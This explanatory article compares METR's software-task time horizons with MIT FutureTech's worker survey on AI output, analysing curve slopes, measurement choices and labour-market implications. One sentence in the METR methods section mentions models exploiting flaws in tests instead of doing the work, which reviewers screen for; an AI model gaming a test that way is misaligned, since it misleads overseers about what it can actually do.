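# Does AI progress on long professional tasks come gradually or in sudden jumps?

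## What are the two readings of AI progress on long tasks?

Large language models are AI programs that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Early models could finish a sentence or answer a short question. Current ones complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and the tasks have grown longer from one release to the next. Researchers disagree about how models become able to do a given kind of work. Success rates might climb slowly, with years of half-usable results along the way, or models might mostly fail until a release arrives that mostly succeeds.

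Two research groups supply much of the evidence. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests models on software and research tasks. MIT FutureTech, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked workers to judge AI output on tasks from their own occupations. As tasks get longer, AI success falls steeply in METR's data but only a little in the MIT survey. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which reports the MIT survey, treats that contrast as a question about how automation arrives, and its title names the two answers.

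### The basic measures

Both groups sort work by task duration, meaning the time a competent person needs for the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia is a one-minute task, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another is a 56-minute task. Task duration does not depend on how long the AI takes. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, so a model may finish a 56-minute task in ten minutes.

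The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's standard, which differs between studies. METR scores most attempts automatically as a pass or a fail. The MIT survey counts a response as a success when an experienced worker rates it usable without edits. A 60% success rate therefore doesn't mean the same thing in both studies.

The success-duration curve plots success rate against task duration. Because durations run from seconds to days, researchers put them on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the time by equal amounts. For example, six minutes, one hour and ten hours are evenly spaced.

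Success rates are hard to fit with a straight line because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians therefore convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A rate of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, 50% has 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% has about 4.6, so the increase from 90% to 99% is slightly larger on this scale than the increase from 50% to 90%. The slope of the curve is the change in log-odds when task duration grows tenfold. If the slope is near zero, the curve is flat and AI succeeds almost as often on longer tasks as on shorter ones.

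The time horizon is the task duration at which a model succeeds at some chosen rate, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it for any rate: find where the success curve crosses that rate, and read off the duration. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, sets out the standard version of the curve, which is a straight line in log-odds. With durations counted in powers of ten it comes to

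log-odds of success = *b* × (log₁₀ *h* − log₁₀ *t*)

where *t* is the task duration, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the steepness (the slope is −*b*). When *t* equals *h* the right-hand side is zero and the success rate is 50%. Two numbers, horizon and slope, fix the whole curve.

An invented example shows why the time horizon alone is not enough. Models A and B both have a time horizon of one hour. Model A has a slope of −2.2, so it succeeds on 90% of six-minute tasks and 10% of ten-hour tasks. Model B has a slope of −0.2, so it succeeds on 55% and 45% of the same tasks. Model A reaches an 80% success rate on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. For Model B, the formula gives a duration of less than a thousandth of a second, so Model B does not reach 80% on any real task.

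This is also why a time horizon is a poor guide to which tasks people can delegate. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The measure also depends on success falling as tasks get longer, so it hardly applies where that pattern is missing. METR gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should track the hours the job takes. The METR researcher who described this result did not know why.

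### A steep curve moving right, a flat curve moving up

Mertens and colleagues describe a continuum between crashing waves, in which capabilities jump abruptly over a narrow set of tasks, and rising tides, in which they improve continuously and broadly. A crashing wave is a steep curve that moves to the right, and a rising tide is a nearly flat curve that moves up. Giving each invented model a successor shows the difference.

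| Task duration | Model A | A's successor | Model B | B's successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 90% | 99% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Nearly all of the gain from Model A to its successor is on tasks that take between one and ten hours, where the success rate rises by 40 points. Six-minute tasks had little room to improve, and 100-hour tasks still fail nine times in ten. Gains are concentrated near the limit of what the model can do, and success on tasks far beyond that limit barely improves until the limit gets close. Model B's successor gains about ten points on tasks of every length, so no group of tasks goes from failure to success all at once. In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens, the paper's lead author, compared the two cases to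 standing on a beach. In the first, a wave knocks over a few people, while in the second, "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step."

For a straight line in log-odds, moving "right" and moving "up" are the same movement. Model B's line rose by 0.4, which is equivalent to sliding it right until the horizon is 100 hours. So B's time horizon grew a hundredfold while no task gained more than about ten percentage points, and A's grew only tenfold while some tasks gained 40. The slope distinguishes the two readings, since a fast-growing time horizon is compatible with either.

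The MIT researchers use "crashing wave" to describe a pattern they see in METR's data, but METR itself stressed the regularity of the trend rather than any leap in it. Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% time horizon had grown exponentially from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's more recent work also reports fast growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do less well on work that calls for judgment than on coding.

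The two data sets do not appear to contradict each other. Nguyen and Fithian list the MIT paper among critiques of the time horizon outside software. That is reasonable, because the curve could be steep for debugging and flat for drafting a staff memo. But the MIT paper goes further, arguing that rising tides are the primary form of AI progress across the text-based work it surveyed.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

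People call AI progress "sudden" when success drops sharply as tasks get longer, when success climbs sharply from one year to the next, or when a model's results change unpredictably from one attempt to another. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using one word for these three separate patterns, each of which needs its own evidence.

The slope measures how much success rates drop as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. This compares short and long tasks at a single date, so it doesn't show how fast performance is changing.

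Measuring change over calendar time requires comparing releases. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a surprise about this kind of change. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model was then at around five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The surprise came from the distance between two curves, so it was about the speed of progress, regardless of the curves' slopes.

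A model's results are unpredictable when it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. A model that succeeds on half of all hour-long tasks might complete half of them every time and the other half never, or it might have an even chance on each one. METR's page of measurements reports something in between for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

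How steeply a model's success rate falls with task length doesn't determine how fast that rate improves over time. If Model A's curve stays steep while its horizon takes ten years to grow from one hour to ten, its success rate on a ten-hour task takes a decade to climb from 10% to 50%, which is gradual. If Model B's nearly flat curve rises by 2.2 log-odds in a single year, its success rate on everything from six-minute to ten-hour tasks goes from about 50% to about 90%, which is sudden. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't guarantee a slow transition. Neither the slope nor the trend across releases shows how reliably a model performs a repeated task, because both are calculated from averages over many tasks and attempts.

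The MIT definition of a crashing wave already combines two of these ideas, abruptness and narrowness, and coverage of the paper blends them further. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) credits METR with evidence that models jump from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". That describes change over calendar time, and a few years includes many model releases. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, describes the crashing wave as "sudden discontinuous jumps", a stronger claim than METR's smooth curves support. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* says the debate is moving from when jobs disappear to "how quickly do tasks shift?", which a flat slope cannot answer. (The Krass and Axios articles describe a first version of the survey with about 17,000 evaluations; the July 2026 version has more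 than 60,000.) Mertens and colleagues estimate speed separately, from the models' release dates, and find rapid improvement.

### How much warning

The two readings differ in how much warning workers would get. If Model A is the right picture, someone whose assignments typically take ten hours tries the current release, sees it fail nine times out of ten, and reasonably concludes that the job is safe. The next release then does half the assignments. MIT FutureTech's statement says that workers in such an economy could be "blindsided". If Model B is the right picture, the same person already gets usable work about half the time and can see it improving. Mertens told Murray that gradual change leaves governments and firms, as well as workers, "a window to adapt".

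Gradual progress also has a drawback, which Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. When AI improves at all tasks at once, workers gain little by moving to tasks that AI currently does less well, whereas a steep curve leaves the longest tasks unaffected for a while. Firms face a similar trade-off. A manager can give Model A the six-minute tasks and keep the ten-hour ones, but has to check Model B's work on tasks of any length.

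A steep curve can also be predictable. If its edge advances as regularly as Kwa and colleagues found, anyone can estimate when it will reach a given duration. Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But someone with ten-hour assignments would have to get any warning from how models do on one-hour tasks, which may be part of someone else's job.

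## What did thousands of workers say about AI output on their own kind of work?

The evidence for the rising tide view comes from a survey that Mertens and colleagues began in September 2025 on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Workers read a short assignment from their own occupation and answers to it from five AI models, then scored how usable each answer was. The July 2026 version of the paper draws on 60,845 scores and 12,078 assignments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and an unnamed technology company funded the work.

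The researchers wanted to cover nearly the whole range of American occupations, so they had to keep every assignment short enough for a stranger to read and judge online. This limit shaped both the tasks and the results.

### From job descriptions to assignments

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into 18,786 short task statements. Much of this is physical work, which a text-only language model cannot do. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, estimate how much time such a model would save a worker of average expertise on each task without loss of quality. They kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of at least 10%.

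This threshold includes tasks where AI helps with only a small part of the work. The instructions to GPT-4 listed surgery and physical therapy as examples of savings below 10%, but put scientific experiments in which AI helps to document the protocol at 10% to 25%. Mertens and colleagues point out that when Eloundou and colleagues classified tasks by their AI exposure in 2024, they required a saving of 50%.

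A task statement is too vague to test, so GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, wrote six specific assignments for each one. Each assignment described one realistic situation in about 150 words, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. GPT-5 then checked whether each assignment covered a meaningful part of the O\*NET task, could be completed using only text, and contained all the necessary information. Assignments that failed were rewritten up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that never yielded enough valid assignments, which left 11,536. The July results cover 6,648 of those, with up to two assignments each.

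GPT-5 was also one of the 41 models whose answers the workers scored. That might favour GPT-5 and models that write like it, but it would matter more for comparisons between models than for the effect of task duration.

The examples in the paper give a sense of the range.

| Workers' estimate of the time needed | O\*NET task, in brief | What the model had to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | Prepare restaurant checks | Three bills for a table of five, with happy-hour prices, two tax rates and a gift card |
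| 30 minutes | Help students outside class | A plan for a video session with a student whose essay is due the next day |
| 4 hours | Create project status presentations | A 10–12 slide presentation on a software project that is three weeks behind |
| 1 week | Devise programmes to develop future executives | A design for a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees |

The restaurant assignment is the whole job except for writing the bills out by hand. In the tutoring assignment, the model only had to outline what a tutor would do, whereas a tutor would spend the half hour teaching the student. The researchers tried to screen for this problem by telling GPT-5 that writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most a tenth of a home health aide's task of helping them eat. Even so, some tasks in the survey are plans for work rather than the work itself.

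The workers estimated that most assignments would take a person between one and ten hours. In the first version of the paper, which has about a quarter as much data, the median was two and a half hours, and a tenth of the assignments took 30 hours or more.

### Who scored the answers, and how

The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. They range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some are very small, such as a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so an average over all 41 understates what the best models of 2025 could do.

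Every model received the same prompt and had one attempt, with a limit of 700 words. It couldn't ask questions, open a file or revise its answer after feedback. The limit is ample for a restaurant bill, but the leadership programme required selection criteria, a curriculum, and plans for measuring results and managing risks, all in roughly a page and a half. A person who needed a week for this assignment would presumably produce more than that, so the longest tasks in the survey may be easier for a model than their durations suggest.

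To take part, workers had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on Prolific, and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. Some of the workers described as "experienced" were therefore fairly new to their occupation. The experience rule alone excluded 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. For some occupations, the researchers could verify participants' work history, and those participants answered much like everyone else.

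Each participant chose a task from a list for their occupation and read one assignment. If they didn't understand it, or found it unrealistic or unrepresentative of the task, they got another. They then scored five answers, each from a different model, without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take, and all of the survey's results use this estimate as the task duration. Errors in these estimates could flatten the curve, which matters when comparing it with METR's much steeper one.

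The scores run from 1 to 9 and describe how a hypothetical manager would view the answer. The paper reports the share of answers at or above 7, at or above 8, and at 9. Subtraction gives the shares below 7, at exactly 7, and at exactly 8.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | 40.0% together with 4–6 |
| 4–6 | Useful, but a person has to edit it | |
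| 7 | Usable as delivered, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as success because output at that level needs no edits. By this measure, the models succeeded 60% of the time. Relatively few answers only just passed, and nearly half of the successful ones received the top score, so either the models often beat an average worker at this kind of writing or the participants graded generously.

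In the first version of the survey, no more than about a tenth of answers scored 3 or lower, so most unsuccessful answers were still of some use and needed editing rather than replacing. A worker using these models would notice that help long before the models could do the task alone.

Two of the paper's examples show what separated good answers from bad ones. In one, a restaurant assignment, two of the three bills share a $12 plate of calamari that is half price before 6 p.m., so each should carry $3. The bad answer put $6 on both, which made each bill $3.24 too high after tax. Anyone who redoes the arithmetic can see the mistake.

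The other example asks for a weekend staff schedule at a 150-room hotel, with a limit of 760 working hours. The good answer listed every shift with its hours, which add up to 514. The bad answer included a claim that it met the limit, but no total. The participant found it confusing and said it missed steps, although its shifts come to about 400 hours, which is within the limit. Scores in this survey therefore depend on presentation as well as correctness, as they would with a real manager, whereas an automatic test of computer code only checks whether the code works.

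Because paid online surveys attract people who click through without reading, the researchers excluded about 43% of the data they collected and gathered replacements. They removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, hurried through pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible task durations or scored all the answers alike. This probably made the curve more accurate, because random clicking would produce the same success rate on short and long tasks and so flatten the curve. But the rule against uniform scores may also have removed people who read five equally good answers.

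The order of the answers may also have skewed the scores. Until February 2026 the five answers appeared in fixed positions, and people may score the first answer they read differently from the last. In the first version of the paper, the slope was −0.34 for answers in a fixed order and −0.22 for answers in a random order. Both slopes are shallow, and the random order, which is the better design, gave the shallower one.

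### How success changes with task duration

Mertens and colleagues fit the same kind of curve that METR uses, a straight line in log-odds. With all models and occupations pooled and 7 as the passing score, the result is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(task duration in minutes)

For a 15-minute task, the logarithm is about 1.18, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.32 = 0.70, a success rate of 67%. For a ten-hour (600-minute) task, the logarithm is about 2.78, so the log-odds fall to 0.27 and the success rate to 57%. The models' success rate therefore drops by only ten percentage points when a task takes a person 40 times as long.

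The researchers repeated the fit with 8 and 9 as passing scores. Their coefficients give these success rates:

| Task duration | Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | Average worker or better (8 or more) | Better than average worker (9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 46% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |
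| All tasks in the survey | 60% | 49.7% | 27% |

The curve is also flat at stricter standards than "minimally sufficient", so that standard's leniency doesn't explain the flatness. The slope is −0.26 at average-worker quality and −0.21 at superior quality, both slightly flatter than at the lowest standard. Raising the standard lowers the curve by a similar amount at all task lengths.

However, the time horizon depends heavily on the passing score. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours if the passing score is 7, but at two to three hours if it is 8. If it is 9, the curve stays below 50% on every real task. The one-point difference between 7 and 8 changes the time horizon almost fortyfold, but changes success on any given task by about ten percentage points. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates over time rather than time horizons.

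Part of the already small decline comes from differences between occupations. AI may do worse in jobs with longer tasks for other reasons, such as the specialised knowledge those jobs require. When the researchers adjusted for occupation, participants' backgrounds and the model that wrote the answer, in various combinations, the slope shrank to between −0.17 and −0.25.

Task duration is also a poor predictor of whether a particular answer passes. In the first version of the paper, the basic fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.0085. This statistic is 0 when a variable has no predictive value and approaches 1 when predictions are nearly perfect. Adding the model's size and age raised it only to 0.017. When the researchers sorted the tasks into ten groups by duration, the groups' average success rates fell almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for 98% of the differences between groups. With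 84 much smaller groups, the line accounted for less than a fifth of the differences. The smooth decline therefore describes averages over large groups, and whether a model succeeds at a particular task depends almost entirely on something other than the task's length.

### Differences between occupations

O\*NET sorts occupations into "job families" such as management or health care support. Success was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. This gap doesn't mean that AI is better at fixing machines than at law, because the screening removed purely physical tasks, leaving only the written part of a repairer's job but much more of a lawyer's.

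In about half of the job families, success rates show a statistically reliable decline as tasks get longer, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. At those slopes, making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. In the remaining families, the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A slope may be indistinguishable from zero only because the sample is too small to detect a decline. In the first version, legal work had a slope of −0.04, but this came from only 250 scores, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.67 to 0.59. That range is compatible with a loss of 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in duration and also with a gain. Only six of the 22 families showed a reliable decline in that version. With three and a half times as much data, about half do, so some of the curves that first looked flat had a real slope, and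 more data could reveal others.

More data also removed the main exception to the rising tide pattern. The first version reported a slope of −0.93 for personal care and service jobs, several times steeper than the average, based on 485 scores. In the July version, no reliable slope is steeper than −0.39, so the declines that have emerged with more data are shallow.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between task duration and success in one area of work can't be assumed to hold in another. The pooled slope of −0.27 is an average over different jobs, so it is weaker evidence for a general law, and a lawyer or an engineer can learn little from it about their own work.

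### Larger models and newer models

The survey includes small and large models of the same age, and old and new models of similar size, so the researchers could separate two ways in which AI improves. They compared 20 models with more than 100 billion parameters to 21 smaller ones. They also compared leading models from 2025 to leading models from the two years before. (Developers don't publish the size of many commercial models, so the first of these groupings involves some guesswork.)

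Larger models have the steeper curve, with a slope of −0.32 against −0.23 for smaller ones. Newer and older models have almost the same slope, −0.27 and −0.28, but the newer models' curve is higher. The first version of the paper gives complete equations for all four groups, with slopes a little steeper than in July but the same pattern:

| Models | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks |
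| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 billion parameters | 72% | 59% |
| 100 billion parameters or fewer | 62% | 52% |
| Released in 2025 | 70% | 59% |
| Released in 2023 or 2024 | 63% | 51% |

Greater size adds ten percentage points on the short tasks and seven on the long ones, while being newer adds seven points on the short tasks and eight on the long ones. This difference remains when the researchers account for size and age together, and it appears at all three quality standards. Mertens and colleagues describe the effect of size as a rotation of the curve and the effect of age as a parallel shift. The changes developers made between 2023 and 2025, apart from making models bigger, helped with long tasks as much as with short ones.

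The gains here are similar across task lengths because the curve is nearly flat to begin with. It has stayed flat from older to newer models, with no sign that newer models are improving mainly on short tasks. A parallel shift alone is not evidence for a rising tide, since METR's steep curves also move roughly in parallel as models improve.

To track change over time more closely, the researchers picked the leading models available in each quarter, from three in the second quarter of 2024 (GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Qwen 2 72B) to ten in the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% to above 70% over that period. Across tasks that take from five minutes to 24 hours, it rose by between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year.

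Those gains are similar across task durations partly because the method assumes they are. It adds a term for each model's release date to the basic curve and keeps the slope fixed, so every task duration gets the same increase in log-odds. In the first version, the researchers checked this assumption by letting the slope vary with release date. The estimated change was −0.03 a year, with a standard error of 0.05, so they found no reason in the data to drop the assumption. Separate fits for each quarter were also consistent with the trend, though with wider margins of error.

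Participants scored old and new models during the same months, and any one person's five answers could include both. This is a clear strength for measuring progress, because people's expectations of AI have risen since 2023. If the researchers had collected scores year by year, stricter scoring in later years might have hidden some of the improvement. However, the trend covers only six quarters and starts with three models.

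### Two versions of the results

Many published accounts of the survey give numbers that the researchers have since replaced. Mertens and colleagues released the first version of the paper in spring 2026, and the current version is dated July 21. The lab's web page still lists the current version under the old title, which contained the words "Preliminary Findings".

| | First version, spring 2026 | July 2026 version |
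| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| O\*NET tasks | more than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Data excluded | 34.6% | about 43% |
| Success rate, minimally sufficient | 60% | 60% |
| Slope | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Lowest and highest job family | 46.8% and 72.5% | 49.8% and 69.0% |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The main finding held up well with more than three times the data. The average success rate didn't change, and the slope became slightly flatter. The gap between the best and worst job families narrowed, as expected when larger samples remove some of the noise. The doubling time changed the most in relative terms, but it is also the number most sensitive to small changes in a flat curve.

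The first version appears to be mistaken in reporting that leading models had reached 50% success on three-hour tasks by the second quarter of 2024. The July version puts the same models at about 60% on tasks of an hour and a half. On a curve this flat, doubling the duration lowers success by only about two points, so success on three-hour tasks should have been about 58%. The equation in the first version gives nearly the same answer.

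Press coverage was mostly based on the first version. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quoted the projection of 80% to 95% by 2029, and Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* reported 17,000 evaluations. Murray, writing for MIT's business school, used the July figures.

Some of the coverage also made AI's progress sound slower than the study found. MIT News quoted a Fortune article that compared the progress to "a slow, rising flood", but the researchers call it rapid. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, still held in October 2026 that AI's impact on most occupations may unfold gradually rather than as a sudden shock, according to the summary of an interview with him by Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

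### What the survey leaves out

Every assignment had to be self-contained, which is the most important limitation for long tasks. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes work with files and software, as well as work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people. The assignment for the four-hour presentation in the table of examples supplies the project's budget, delays, defect rates and open risks, along with the fact that two departments disagree about how much of the project is finished. In an office, someone would have to find those numbers in several systems, notice the disagreement and ask colleagues about it. The model didn't have to do any of this work, which could easily take up much of the four hours.

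The researchers tried to limit the problem by keeping only assignments that participants found realistic and representative. But project managers do face situations like this one, so a participant could reasonably call the scenario realistic without meaning that the job consists only of writing the slides.

Participants also judged only the finished answer and had no correct solution to compare it with. They could still check a restaurant bill this way, but nobody can tell from a 700-word plan whether a leadership programme would produce better supervisors. A high score for such a plan means that it looked convincing to someone in the field. Each model answered an assignment once, usually for a single participant, so the survey can't show whether it would succeed again on a second attempt.

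Mertens told Murray that a 60% success rate doesn't mean firms can or should automate 60% of tasks. In practice, the information the models received in the survey may be incomplete, hard to bring together or legally restricted. The first version of the paper adds that a firm has to pay to set up and maintain an AI system, which may not be worthwhile for a small business even when the output is good enough.

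The sample of occupations may also make AI look better than it is. Some jobs have few workers on Prolific, and Mertens and colleagues think it plausible that jobs that are hard to survey are also hard to automate. In the first version, the median wage of the occupations covered was $29 an hour, compared with $33 for the full set the researchers hope to reach, and jobs requiring postgraduate education were slightly under-represented. The July version covers many more tasks, but only a little over half of those that passed the initial screening.

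## How steep is the curve on software and research tasks?

On METR's software and research tasks, success falls roughly seven times as steeply with task duration as it does in the MIT survey. The models METR tested run programs, edit files and correct their own mistakes over many steps, while the models in the survey each wrote one short answer. Most of METR's task durations also come from timing people at work instead of asking them for estimates.

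### How METR builds the curve

METR takes its tasks from three collections, which together run from one-second steps to 30-hour projects.

| Collection | Kind of task | Human time | Tasks, March 2025 | Tasks, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAA | Single steps in software work | 1–30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
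| RE-Bench | AI research and development | 8 hours or more | 7 | 5 |

METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a duration of two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people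 typically attempt each task. For 29% of tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts the task on its own, with limits on time and how much text it can generate. METR's March 2026 note lists eight runs per task as typical, while its results page lists six. After automatic scoring, reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

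METR fits a straight line in log-odds to each model's results, choosing the 50% horizon and steepness that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because some tasks are closely related, METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Reading the slope from two horizons

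Once the line is in place, METR can calculate the time horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is again the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness, measured with natural logarithms. For 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). A steep curve has a large *β*, which brings the two horizons close together, and a flat curve drives them apart. Converting *β* to a change per tenfold increase in duration gives

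slope = −1.39 ÷ log₁₀(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, so the slope is about −1.9. On the survey's main curve, which has a slope of −0.27, the horizon drops from about 100 hours at 50% to less than three seconds at 80%.

Near GPT-5's time horizon, doubling a task's duration lowers the success rate by about 14 percentage points, compared with two in the survey. The fitted success rate falls from 90% at nine minutes to 10% at 34 hours, a more than 200-fold increase in duration. METR's average curve is therefore steeper than the survey's but too gradual to count as a capability cliff.

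The formula also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but this figure shouldn't be taken literally. In the January note on the measure's limits, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of durations, with almost no scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

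Even the 80% horizon depends on all the results, because it comes from one straight line fitted to them. A model that gets better at tasks near the edge of its ability can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. The ratio of the two horizons also depends on the whole fitted line, including any distortions in it.

### Why the fitted slope may be too flat

Claude Opus 4.6's results show how large those distortions can be. Its 50% horizon in METR's standard fit is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the figures in the March note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These give a slope of −1.4, noticeably flatter than GPT-5's. Because of the distortions, this is weak evidence that METR's curve is flattening as models improve or that software is starting to resemble the survey.

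A more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. A steep line predicts near-certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, and the fitting method penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure where the line predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as much against the fit as one where it predicts 50%. Failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole line, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. There are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the line.

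METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR also tried other curves, including ones that always allow a small chance of failure and ones with no fixed formula. Switching between reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. To compare the curves, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The predictions were best when all models shared one slope, so the differences between models' separately fitted slopes seem to be mostly noise.

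The next table shows what several of these choices do to Opus 4.6's slope. (The horizons marked "about" are rounded or worked back from percentages in METR's note.)

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | −1.4 |
| Standard, without public tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min | −1.5 |
| Standard, corrected for errors in task durations | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | −1.8 |
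| Common slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | −1.9 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h | just over 2 h | about −2.2 |

Every change makes the curve steeper. The common slope also agrees with GPT-5's, so −1.9 is a better summary of METR's data than −1.4.

The correction for errors in task durations is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true duration, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors tend to flatten the curve, as errors in the survey's durations do. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the durations, saw how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. But when it added about as much error as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

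A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 models with a flexible curve that all the models share. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, while the relationship between length and difficulty is close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did, mostly because it improved estimates for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

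METR's own tasks show roughly the survey's flat pattern for durations between two and 30 minutes. The steep decline that matters for current models is on longer tasks, and most of the survey's assignments were that long.

### From minutes to a working week

METR has had to keep adding longer tasks as models became able to complete the old ones. The March 2025 paper, which found a doubling time of about seven months, used 170 tasks, of which only 14 took eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, with 31 of at least eight hours, and found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019 but only 131 days for the period since 2023.

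*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the revision, emphasised the faster recent growth. A doubling time of 131 days means about sevenfold growth a year, and the trend since 2024 gives the tenfold growth in the title. Both are much faster than the 3.3-fold growth implied by the original doubling time of seven months.

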